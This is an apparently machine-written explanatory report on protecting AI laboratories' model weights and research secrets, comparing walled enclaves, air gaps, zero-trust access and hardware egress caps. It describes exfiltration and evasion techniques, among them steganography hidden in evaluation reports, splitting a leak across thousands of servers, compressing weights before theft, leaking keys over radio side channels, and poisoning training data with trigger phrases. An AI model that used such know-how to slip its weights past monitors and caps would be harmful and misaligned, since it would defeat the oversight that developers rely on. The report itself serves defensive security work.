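# Walled Enclaves and Zero-Trust Access for Protecting AI Research Environments

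## What is being protected, from whom, and the two ways to guard it

Walled enclaves and zero-trust access are two ways to control who can reach valuable data on a computer network. A walled enclave is a group of machines behind a boundary that traffic can cross only at a few controlled points. Under zero-trust access, software evaluates every request based on the user, the device and the resource, and being on a particular network does not grant access. Companies and governments use both. The choice matters more than usual for a laboratory that trains large AI models, because a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars produces a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

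### What a thief would take

Those files hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of costly processing power, data and engineering skill. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the plan by which the model's layers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

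Weights exist in more than one copy. Training runs periodically save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let a crashed run resume. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and it may be on less closely monitored storage. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route and recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems.

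The training code, which prepares the data and runs the training across many processors, is kept in code repositories and on engineers' own machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, defines research secrets as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way of cleaning data or a trick that makes a model cheaper to run. These secrets are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Weights are much larger, and RAND assumed that those of frontier models take up terabytes. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and block, so a network boundary can protect the weights far better than the ideas behind them.

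The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights are usable immediately, but they give the thief only the model as it was when stolen. A stolen insight improves every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

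Once someone copies a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. A company can cancel a stolen password because it works only when a system the company controls accepts it, but a thief can run stolen weights on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and duplicate them at will. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Research secrets are just as hard to take back, though many lose their value once competitors discover the same thing independently.

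Attackers can also do harm without stealing anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories, extends protection to the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and to the outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. Its goal is to keep the assets unaltered and usable as well as secret. Defences that only watch for data leaving would miss a saboteur who corrupts a training run.

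### Why the weights cannot stay in a vault

A laboratory needs to protect its model weights while they are in use. It could encrypt them and lock the drive in a guarded safe, which would stop nearly every thief but also make the model unusable. RAND found weights in use in five settings: training, research on trained models, internal use by staff, public services that customers reach over the internet, and installations that separate organisations run on their own premises.

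In a normal week, a researcher fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on new examples. A colleague in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, records its internal activity as it answers. Infrastructure engineers replace failed machines and move checkpoints between storage systems. Scheduled jobs load each new checkpoint overnight and test it with no human present. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, write code and launch their own experiments. Access rules therefore have to cover software as well as people. For this reason, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text on zero trust from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "subjects" to include applications and other non-human requesters along with human users.

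The share of this traffic that comes from agents affects the design. A primary case for Thiergart and colleagues is a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research, which earns more by using a model for in-house research than by serving customers with it. Such a laboratory can more easily do without an internet connection, but its weights are in use around the clock, and most requests come from software.

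People can use a model without being able to copy it. A researcher who wants its answers to ten thousand test questions does not need the file containing its weights. RAND observes that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a laboratory can put a narrow software interface between users and the file. One of the sharper disputes among the experts RAND consulted was over how many people should still have direct access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A good interface eases this conflict because it lets a laboratory reduce the number of people who can read the file without stopping everyone else's work.

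### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

How much protection is enough depends on who might attack. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops these attempts |
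| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops these |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institution, standard operation | 100 people with mixed skills, including human intelligence and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
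| OC5 | Top cyber-capable institution, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The scale grades individual operations, so one intelligence service can appear at two levels. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few that matter most to them. A laboratory worried about a state attacker therefore has to ask how high a priority it is for that state, because an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

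The difference between the groups is larger than their budgets suggest. Both upper groups can use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications, and an OC5 operation also draws on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to find or buy. A state that keeps a stock of such flaws pays much less for each new target. Of the 38 attack routes in RAND's catalogue, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only faced criminals may have no defence against those eight. Each category also includes the capabilities of the ones below it, so a state can do whatever a criminal gang can do, and it can recruit an insider or get its own candidate hired.

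These figures are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, industry and the laboratories, who largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The wording of the levels reflects this uncertainty, since SL4 "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, whereas SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to". RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the task force behind the *SL5 Standard* is working to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is best read as a design target that no one has yet tested against an OC5 attacker.

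A laboratory can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to research secrets and suggest that an organisation might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### Two questions about every connection

A walled enclave controls which traffic can reach the machine. In the simplest form, a firewall, a device on the enclave's boundary, compares the source and destination addresses of each connection with a fixed list of rules and drops whatever the list does not permit. Because the rules identify only machines, the firewall does not check who is using them.

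With zero-trust access, a component called the policy engine instead decides whether this person, on this device, should get this item now. It uses what it can learn about the user's identity, the state of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. An enforcement point, a proxy or gateway in front of the resource, then opens or refuses the connection. Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known early example. Rose and colleagues describe the aim as accurate decisions, request by request, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised", which means the design assumes that an attacker is already inside.

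Each check catches attacks that the other misses. A firewall that lets staff laptops reach the training cluster will also let in a thief using a stolen one. The policy engine may stop the thief because the laptop lacks a security update or the request is unlike any its owner has made before. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the enforcement point itself doesn't have to satisfy the policy engine, and if the enforcement point faces the internet, he can attack it from anywhere in the world. A network boundary that keeps his traffic from reaching the enforcement point prevents the attack regardless of the flaw.

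### Perimeter, segment, enclave and air gap

Several terms for network boundaries are used loosely, and vendors have reason to keep them vague. A perimeter is the outer edge of an organisation's network. Its weakness is that it doesn't restrict an intruder who has already crossed it. *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), guidance from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the 2013 breach of the retailer Target. Criminals stole the login of a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to the corporate network for monitoring temperatures. Because nothing inside the network separated the contractor's access from the payment systems, they were able to reach the tills and steal the details of about 40 million payment cards.

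Segmentation provides that separation. The NSA distinguishes macro segmentation, which separates the parts of the network used by different departments, from micro segmentation, which divides a single department's part so that colleagues can reach each other's resources only when they have a specific need. Either would probably have limited the damage at Target. An enclave is a segment with a stricter border. Everything inside it serves one purpose, and traffic enters and leaves only at a few guarded points.

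An air gap goes further and removes the network connection, so data crosses only on physical media or through a special transfer device. Definitions of the term vary. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a post to a mailing list on security rules for companies that issue web certificates, Josefowitz (2022) expected that overcoming a true air gap would require physically manipulating something. Others in the discussion wanted the definition to exclude wireless links explicitly. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a reference article for IT staff, also includes a "logical" air gap, in which systems share a network and only encryption or access rules keep them apart. That arrangement is segmentation, and an intruder with administrator rights can change the access rules, so a laboratory buying an "air-gapped" product should ask whether the systems will still share a network.

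Enclaves and air gaps can also occur together. The *SL5 Standard* puts the weights in enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network.

Zero trust still relies on boundaries, although it is sometimes taken to mean removing them. The NSA recommends controls close to the data "in addition to perimeter defense". Rose and colleagues explain why boundaries remain by comparing the system to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted and the security checkpoint provides no further control over them. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to each aircraft, which shrinks the trusted area but cannot eliminate it. They also describe an enclave with a zero-trust gateway at its edge, and note that the gateway guards the collection as a whole and may be unable to protect each item in it.

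CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the American civilian cybersecurity agency, treats small segments as part of zero trust. Traditional segments admit traffic by network address under manually written rules, whereas a zero-trust segment blocks all traffic by default, evaluates other information about each connection, and keeps checking while the connection lasts. RAND also asks for both designs. Its zero-trust requirement rises with each level up to SL4, where a laboratory must meet the highest grade of CISA's maturity model. SL5 keeps that requirement and adds a completely isolated network for stored weights.

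### An illustrative laboratory

Suppose a laboratory owns one 1-terabyte model, which has about 500 billion parameters at two bytes each and fits on a portable drive. Its 300 researchers work on laptops. One training cluster holds the weights and checkpoints and does all the training, fine-tuning and internal serving. One identity provider authenticates each person and issues a session token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of the user's identity until it expires.

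As a walled enclave, the laboratory would have its boundary around the cluster, with one crossing for incoming jobs and another for outgoing results. The laptops stay outside, so a thief who controls one still has to get a terabyte out through a crossing built for much smaller transfers. With zero-trust access, any of the 300 laptops could request a job from the office or from home, and the policy engine would decide each time, using the identity provider to check the user and the laptop's own report to check its state. An attacker could then try any of the 300 laptops, and one who took over the identity provider could impersonate any of their owners. Under the rule that RAND's stricter experts favour, perhaps 20 or 30 of the researchers could read the weights directly. The other 270 or so would use the model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights.

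## How a walled enclave controls what goes in and out

The walled version of the example laboratory has one crossing for incoming jobs and another for outgoing results. A working laboratory also needs a third for incoming software, because its researchers depend on code that other people publish on the internet. The equipment at each crossing depends on what passes through it, such as a Python package, a training job or an evaluation result.

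### A Python package coming in

On an ordinary network, a researcher can install a Python package with one command. The installer downloads the package and its dependencies from a public index and may run some of their code during installation. Inside an enclave, the command fails because no machine there can reach the index.

Staff have to bring the files in themselves. *The Disconnected Pipeline*, a practitioner's paper on machine learning in closed networks, describes an "ingest workstation", a computer outside the enclave that downloads what the enclave needs. The download has to include all dependencies, at fixed versions. Staff then compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of each file, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. Shakudo, a vendor of AI infrastructure software, adds a check of the publisher's digital signature where one exists. These checks catch files altered on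 the way, but not a package that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, which can happen if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account.

The files next go to a staging area, where scanners examine them before any machine inside the enclave can open them. They then enter the enclave on removable media or through a one-way link, and staff load them onto an internal mirror, a server that works like the public index. The researcher's command now succeeds, but only for files that staff have imported.

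The one-way link is a data diode. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so the receiver cannot send anything back. Ordinary file transfers fail over this link because the sender waits for acknowledgements that cannot arrive, so a relay computer is placed on each side to solve the problem. The sending relay adds redundant data, which the receiving relay uses to repair losses. Intruders who control a firewall can change its rules, but they cannot reverse the flow through a diode even if they control both relays. A diode restricts only the direction of travel, so one that points into the enclave will carry malware as well as clean packages.

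Mirrors also take work to maintain. *The Disconnected Pipeline* points out that a closed network needs its own copy of the operating system's software repositories, and that staff must reconfigure machine-learning libraries that try to download models from the internet while running. Security patches also have to be imported, so a laboratory that imports patches once a month leaves known flaws open for up to a month longer, and any malware that gets inside can exploit them.

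### A training job submitted from outside

The researcher writes training code on a laptop outside the wall and submits it as a job. The laptop connects to a job gateway, a server in a small buffer network between the laptops and the cluster. The firewall in front of the gateway checks the addresses in each packet's header and the port number, which identifies the service the packet is for. It allows packets from the laptops to the gateway's job-submission port and drops all others.

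A second firewall separates the gateway from the cluster. It allows only connections that the cluster starts, so the cluster's scheduler contacts the gateway every few seconds and collects any waiting jobs. This is weaker than a data diode, because data flows both ways once the scheduler has connected, and a compromised gateway could attack the scheduler through its replies.

If researchers can only choose settings for programs that are already inside the enclave, the gateway can check every field against a list of allowed values. Research rarely works that way, because a new training method is a new program, and a firewall cannot determine whether a program will train the model or copy its weights into a log file. The laboratory can review new code before it runs near the weights, or run it somewhere that has no weights. The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, uses both methods.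 It bans interactive coding sessions on the machines that hold the weights and allows only tested and signed code there, while unreviewed experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

### An evaluation result going out

When a job finishes, it leaves behind test scores, logs and perhaps a new checkpoint. Only the scores should leave the enclave. A device called a guard controls this transfer by checking each message's content as well as its address. The guard terminates the incoming connection, extracts the message and compares it with a strict description of the permitted format. It then writes a new message containing only the permitted fields and sends that on. Rewriting the message discards anything a malicious program has hidden in packet headers or file metadata. A human reviewer can decide cases that the automatic rules don't settle.

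A good guard is harder to buy than a firewall. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on, off-the-shelf commercial products generally lack the advanced filtering found in high-assurance guards.

A guard can stop more when the laboratory defines the format more tightly. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 questions and the report gives the model's confidence in each answer as a 64-bit number, for a total of 80 kilobytes. Most of those digits mean nothing to the reader, so a malicious program could replace them with stolen data, a technique called steganography. If the guard permits only "right" or "wrong" for each question, the report shrinks to 1.25 kilobytes. If it permits only the overall percentage, the report has almost no room for hidden data.

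Even with the loosest of these formats, a thief would need 12.5 million reports to carry out one terabyte of weights, but a research secret that fits on a page could leave in a single report. Free text, such as the model's written answers, is the hardest material to check because it has no fixed format to enforce. To protect the weights, the laboratory can fall back on an egress cap, a hard limit on total outgoing data that applies regardless of content.

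A diode pointing outward would stop an attacker from sending commands back through the channel that carries results out. But a laboratory that also has a diode pointing inward has a two-way link. An attacker could send instructions through the inward diode and receive data through the outward one, so the staging area and the guard would still have to catch the attack.

### The two layers of the SL5 network

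The *SL5 Standard* arranges these parts in two layers. Its task force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June without changing the version number.

Most research happens in the outer layer, called the SL5 Network. It has no connection to any external network, but it can cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series at each end of a link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The network's isolation therefore depends partly on cryptography, because data may travel through cables far from any building the laboratory controls. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryptors.

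The Weight Enclaves sit inside this network and hold the protected weights, along with every system that has to read them, including those for training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and answering queries. A laboratory can have several enclaves, but each must fit within a single facility, and no network link may join one directly to another. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media, which implies that smaller transfers can pass through the outer network.

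These rules could prevent a laboratory from training one model across several sites, because the machines in such a run normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning in which staff carry the updates between sites once a day. They ask readers for better ideas.

The draft calls the Weight Enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but the same passage provides for code deployment and API access across their boundary. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Under the usual definition, a system with such an interface is not air-gapped from the machines that send it requests. The enclave has a closely guarded network connection to the outer layer, which is itself air-gapped.

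The difference matters when the attacker is already in the outer network. Someone on the internet would have to cross the air gap and then the inner boundary. A recruited employee at a terminal in the outer network, or a malicious package that staff have imported, faces only the inner boundary and can send it requests until one exposes a flaw. The outer network also runs a lot of code that no human has reviewed, because Thiergart and colleagues want automated research to proceed quickly there. The inner boundary should therefore treat every request from the outer network as possibly hostile. The draft does not yet specify how far apart the two layers should be physically, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

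In the example laboratory, the 300 researchers would do their model work at terminals on the outer network. Their internet-connected laptops would have no route to that network.

### Screening what comes in

An AI laboratory imports software packages and a far larger volume of training data, which can include text, images, audio, video and code. Thiergart and colleagues require all imports to wait in staging areas physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors examine them. The transfer equipment admits only what passes, and anything that fails goes into quarantine. The laboratory sets stricter thresholds for material that could do more harm, such as training data and the code that runs its infrastructure.

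Conventional malware scanners look mainly for harmful programs, but data that harms a model can be ordinary text. An attacker might publish web pages that cause any model trained on them to behave differently when a certain phrase appears in its input. Source code can contain a passage written to mislead an AI system that reviews it. Neither the web pages nor the code contains a virus, and each sentence may look harmless on its own.

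Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody has solved this problem. They write that the best available measures "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they tell laboratories to fund research on detection. Under the detailed rules, human reviewers see only the material that the detectors flag or cannot process, and a laboratory may review just a sample of that. Content that fools the detectors therefore enters without human review.

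Staging still stops cruder attacks, and it forces all outside data through one place where the laboratory can keep records. Thiergart and colleagues require a log of which detector version screened which data, so that staff can rescan old material when detection improves. A later scan might find poisoned data only after a model has trained on it, but the laboratory would at least know about the problem.

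A walled enclave is better at preventing theft than sabotage. Limiting the volume of outgoing data can keep model weights inside without anyone having to understand that data, but to stop a few poisoned documents from entering, someone has to recognise their purpose.

### Break-ins through the boundary devices

A VPN gateway gives remote staff an encrypted connection into an internal network. Like firewalls, VPN gateways are computers that run complicated software, and many of these devices can be reached from the internet. A state that finds a flaw in one can use it to enter the network the device was meant to protect.

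The broadest recent figures come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Software exploits were the most common starting point for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 32%, and led the list for the sixth year in a row. On average, attackers began exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before the software's maker released a patch, so even a laboratory that installs every patch on the day of release can be too late.

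The 32% covers all kinds of software. According to Particle News' *M-Trends 2026 Finds 22-Second Handoffs, Exploited Breaches and a Vishing Spike* (2026), the most exploited flaws were in business applications from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. The share of intrusions that began at a firewall or VPN gateway must therefore be below 32%, but neither account includes it.

Kutscher found that espionage groups target VPN gateways and routers, which typically lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Many of these devices can also record the traffic passing through them, so an intruder can collect unencrypted passwords without touching another machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) put the median time before discovery at 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on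 network appliances, the average was 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how it got in.

One campaign against Cisco firewalls shows how hard it can be to remove a state attacker. In September 2025, CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* warned that attackers were using previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the firewalls without logging in. They had also altered the devices' read-only memory, so their access survived reboots and upgrades. The directive gave civilian agencies until the end of the next day to submit memory captures from their public-facing Cisco ASA firewalls. CISA noted that another Cisco line, Firepower, has a start-up check that would detect the altered memory.

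On Firepower devices, the attackers used another method, a backdoor called Firestarter. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that investigators found it on a device at a federal agency. It survives by rewriting a configuration file that controls which programs run at start-up. The attackers installed it before the agency applied Cisco's September patches, and it remained afterwards. In March 2026, nearly six months after the first break-in, they used it to reinstall a tool that had earlier given them the device's configurations, credentials and encryption keys. Cisco (2026) acknowledged that the mechanism survives an upgrade to the patched releases. An ordinary reboot did not remove it either, and staff had to disconnect the power. CyberScoop calls the group state-sponsored, but neither Cisco nor CISA named a country.

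Similar cases continued through 2026. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws* (2026) reported a federal deadline of 12 September for patching products from three companies that make boundary equipment. In November, CISA added a flaw in SonicWall's firewall software to its list of exploited vulnerabilities after reports that attackers might be using it to bypass login checks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags SonicWall SonicOS MFA Bypass Flaw Amid Reports of Possible Exploitation* (2026).

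That month CISA also gave agencies three days to fix Cisco Expressway, a gateway that carries calls and meetings through a company's firewall. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026) describes an intrusion, reported by the Russian security firm F6, in which attackers took full control of two internet-facing machines and moved from them to two internal ones. Cisco had released a fix a month earlier, so prompt patching might have prevented this intrusion. CISA told agencies to check for signs of a break-in as well as patch, which was sensible after Firestarter.

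Old equipment makes the problem worse. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that states exploit firewalls, routers and VPN gateways whose makers no longer issue patches. A binding directive now requires US civilian agencies to list such devices within three months and remove those already out of support within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Boundary devices attract attackers because they reach far into a network and connect to the systems that manage identities, CISA explains in a passage quoted by SANS, a security training organisation.

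An attacker who took over the illustrative laboratory's first firewall could rewrite its rules and reach the job gateway from the internet. The second firewall would still block further access, but if both came from the same maker, the same flaw might let the attacker through both. Buying from two makers reduces that risk, as it does for the SL5 encryptors. It also means staff must learn two systems, and the NIST text warns that the added complexity can lead to configuration mistakes.

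Nearly all of these attacks started from the internet. The *SL5 Standard* removes that starting point by having no device in its outer network or Weight Enclaves that an outsider can connect to. An attacker can then exploit a flaw in the inner boundary only after crossing the air gap.

### Crossing an air gap on a USB drive

States do cross air gaps. In *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022) of the security company ESET survey the known malware built for this purpose. They counted only toolkits that set up a covert, offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, and found 17 over 15 years. Four of these came to light in the first half of 2020 alone, according to Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021). All 17 were for espionage, and all used USB drives to carry data in and out.

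In the usual pattern, the attacker first infects an internet-connected computer that belongs to someone who also works on the isolated network. When that person plugs in a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto the drive. The person unknowingly carries it to the isolated network, where the malware runs on a machine, collects files and hides them on the drive. When the drive is plugged back into the first computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz also describe offline toolkits, which don't use an infected internet-connected computer and so need someone to carry the drive for the attacker.

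Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the most famous malware to cross an air gap. It reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives, and damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It did this without sending anything out, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped it.

The count of 17 is a minimum, since it includes only toolkits that someone found and analysed. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that ESET has since found that a group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated government systems in Europe at least three times, again using USB drives.

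SecurityWeek also reports that all 17 toolkits targeted only Windows. AI training clusters generally run Linux, so none of these toolkits would have worked on one unchanged. This offers limited protection, because the attackers wrote for the computers their victims used, and a state that wanted an AI laboratory's data would write for Linux. The ingest workstation, which handles every drive going in, may also run Windows.

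USB drives are a particular danger to model weights because a single drive can hold the illustrative laboratory's whole model, which would take years to send through a tightly limited network link. The *SL5 Standard* relies on removable media for large transfers between enclaves, so it cannot ban them. It requires encryption instead, so that a thief cannot read a stolen drive without the key. A laboratory can bring files in on write-once discs that then stay in the enclave, which removes the return trip that the espionage toolkits depend on. It can also disable USB ports on every machine except a few import stations. ESET says up-to-date security software can block several of the types of exploit involved, but warns that air gapping "is not a silver bullet" where systems are outdated or employees are careless.

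In laboratory demonstrations, researchers have infected an isolated computer with malware that makes its cables or components give off radio signals, or varies the sound of its fans, so that a nearby receiver can decode the data. None of the 17 toolkits used such a channel, and a USB drive is simpler and carries far more data. The method requires a receiver close by and malware already on the isolated machine, and getting the malware there is harder than getting the data out.

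The method is too slow to steal whole models. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A state could therefore use a radio channel to obtain the key to an encrypted drive and steal the drive while staff were carrying it between sites. This is one reason for a laboratory that faces a threat from a state to shield the rooms and racks where it keeps its keys, although no one has publicly reported catching an attacker doing this.

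## Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress cap works without recognising what is leaving, but only if the laboratory can set it low enough to keep the weights from leaving while still letting out everything its staff need. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post, is an early detailed argument for such caps. With a low enough limit, attackers who controlled every server in the enclave would still have to break in physically to get the weights.

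### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

T = S / (R × f)

where S is the size of the weights in bits after compression, R is the capped rate in bits per second, and f is the share of that rate the thief can use without being noticed. The example laboratory's 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. If the thief can use the whole rate, so that f is 1, the theft takes this long:

| Outgoing rate | Weights as stored | Weights compressed fourfold |
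|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | 231 days |

A thief who can use only a tenth of the rate needs ten times as long, which turns 231 days into more than six years. The laboratory can fix R in hardware, but it has to estimate S and f, and the thief will be trying to reduce S and raise f. A cautious laboratory would assume that f is 1 and that the thief compresses the data well.

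### How much text fits under the cap

A cap of 100 kilobits per second lets out about 1.1 gigabytes a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts about 17 bits per token of uncompressed text, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. At that size, about 520 million tokens a day fit under the cap. If each of the example laboratory's 300 researchers reads 100,000 tokens of model output a day, about the length of a short book, together they need an average of 6 kilobits per second. AI agents could need far more. Sending 10 billion tokens a day out of the enclave would take an average of 1.9 megabits per second.

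Compression also helps here. The laboratory can keep the same small, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary and send only corrections to its predictions, so predictable words take up almost no space. Rinberg and colleagues adapted a small model to each topic and compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size, or 1.7 bits per token. At that rate, the agents' 10 billion tokens would need about 190 kilobits per second, still nearly twice the cap.

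They also tested a scheme that sends just ten bits per problem. A weaker model outside the enclave drafts a solution and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a stronger model inside answers them. On problems that only stronger models had solved, the weaker model then got 23% to 72% right on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate the scheme's benefit, because the stronger model could see the correct solutions when it answered, and on the easier benchmarks the weaker model did almost as well when it answered its own questions.

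A public service is much harder to fit under a cap. Redwood Research cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 26 megabits per second uncompressed, enough to carry the example model out in less than four days. Traffic has grown since. A commenter on *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that the weights are also 1 to 10 terabytes.

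Redwood Research was more hopeful in 2024. It imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a 100,000-token book for everyone on Earth, and calculated that the books would take up only a tenth as much space as the weights. That assumed 0.1 bits per token, which Redwood's small experiment suggested compression alone was unlikely to achieve. At the 1.7 bits that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, the books would take up 170 terabytes. Redwood estimated a 25% chance, roughly, that caps on outgoing data could cheaply force thieves to attack the building itself, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. A laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research has better odds than one that also offers it to the public.

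### A limit built into the hardware

The *SL5 Standard* requires the cap for its Weight Enclaves, the inner networks that hold the weights. In control SC-7(10), Thiergart and colleagues ask for hardware that limits the outgoing rate so strictly that theft fails "even if attempts go undetected". Monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden data supplement the cap, which has to hold even if they all fail. The control does not set a figure, so each laboratory chooses a rate at which stealing its model would take unacceptably long for the thief.

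The control rests on a stated assumption that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the laboratory needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep it true:

- Systems that need large volumes of model data can run inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.
- The enclave can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer.
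- It can combine results before sending them, or extract only the part the researcher needs.
- The protected model can send out a short experiment plan, which less capable models in the outer network then carry out.

The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder who takes over a server can change any limit set in its software. Redwood Research suggests outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit. It also suggests splitting the optical signal so that several independent devices, built by different manufacturing processes, can each count the data. Designers also have to account for information that can be carried by the timing of messages.

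The cap must also apply to the total data leaving through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own cap, this attacker could extract data 10,000 times as fast as a single server's cap allows.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses an early version of these limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls among more than 100 new security measures and describes them as more experimental than the rest. Anthropic found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult to steal model weights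 before anyone noticed, and it called the controls a step towards air-gapped networks, should those become necessary. The paper gives no rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The scope of the new security measures excluded state attackers who target Anthropic specifically.

Keri Warr of Anthropic has since co-written papers on compressing model outputs and on detecting data hidden in them. According to the LessWrong commenter, the company's February 2026 risk report discussed securing "multi-terabyte model weights". At three terabytes, all the times in the table above would triple.

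### Shrinking the weights before stealing them

Companies compress models to make them run faster and need the compressed version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the weights can be made when such damage is acceptable. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook. It then repeats the process on the remaining error up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the full set of weights and briefly trains the model to repair the damage from compression.

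On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15, about a fourteenth of the original size. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used 1 billion tokens of training data, about 0.01% of what the original had needed.

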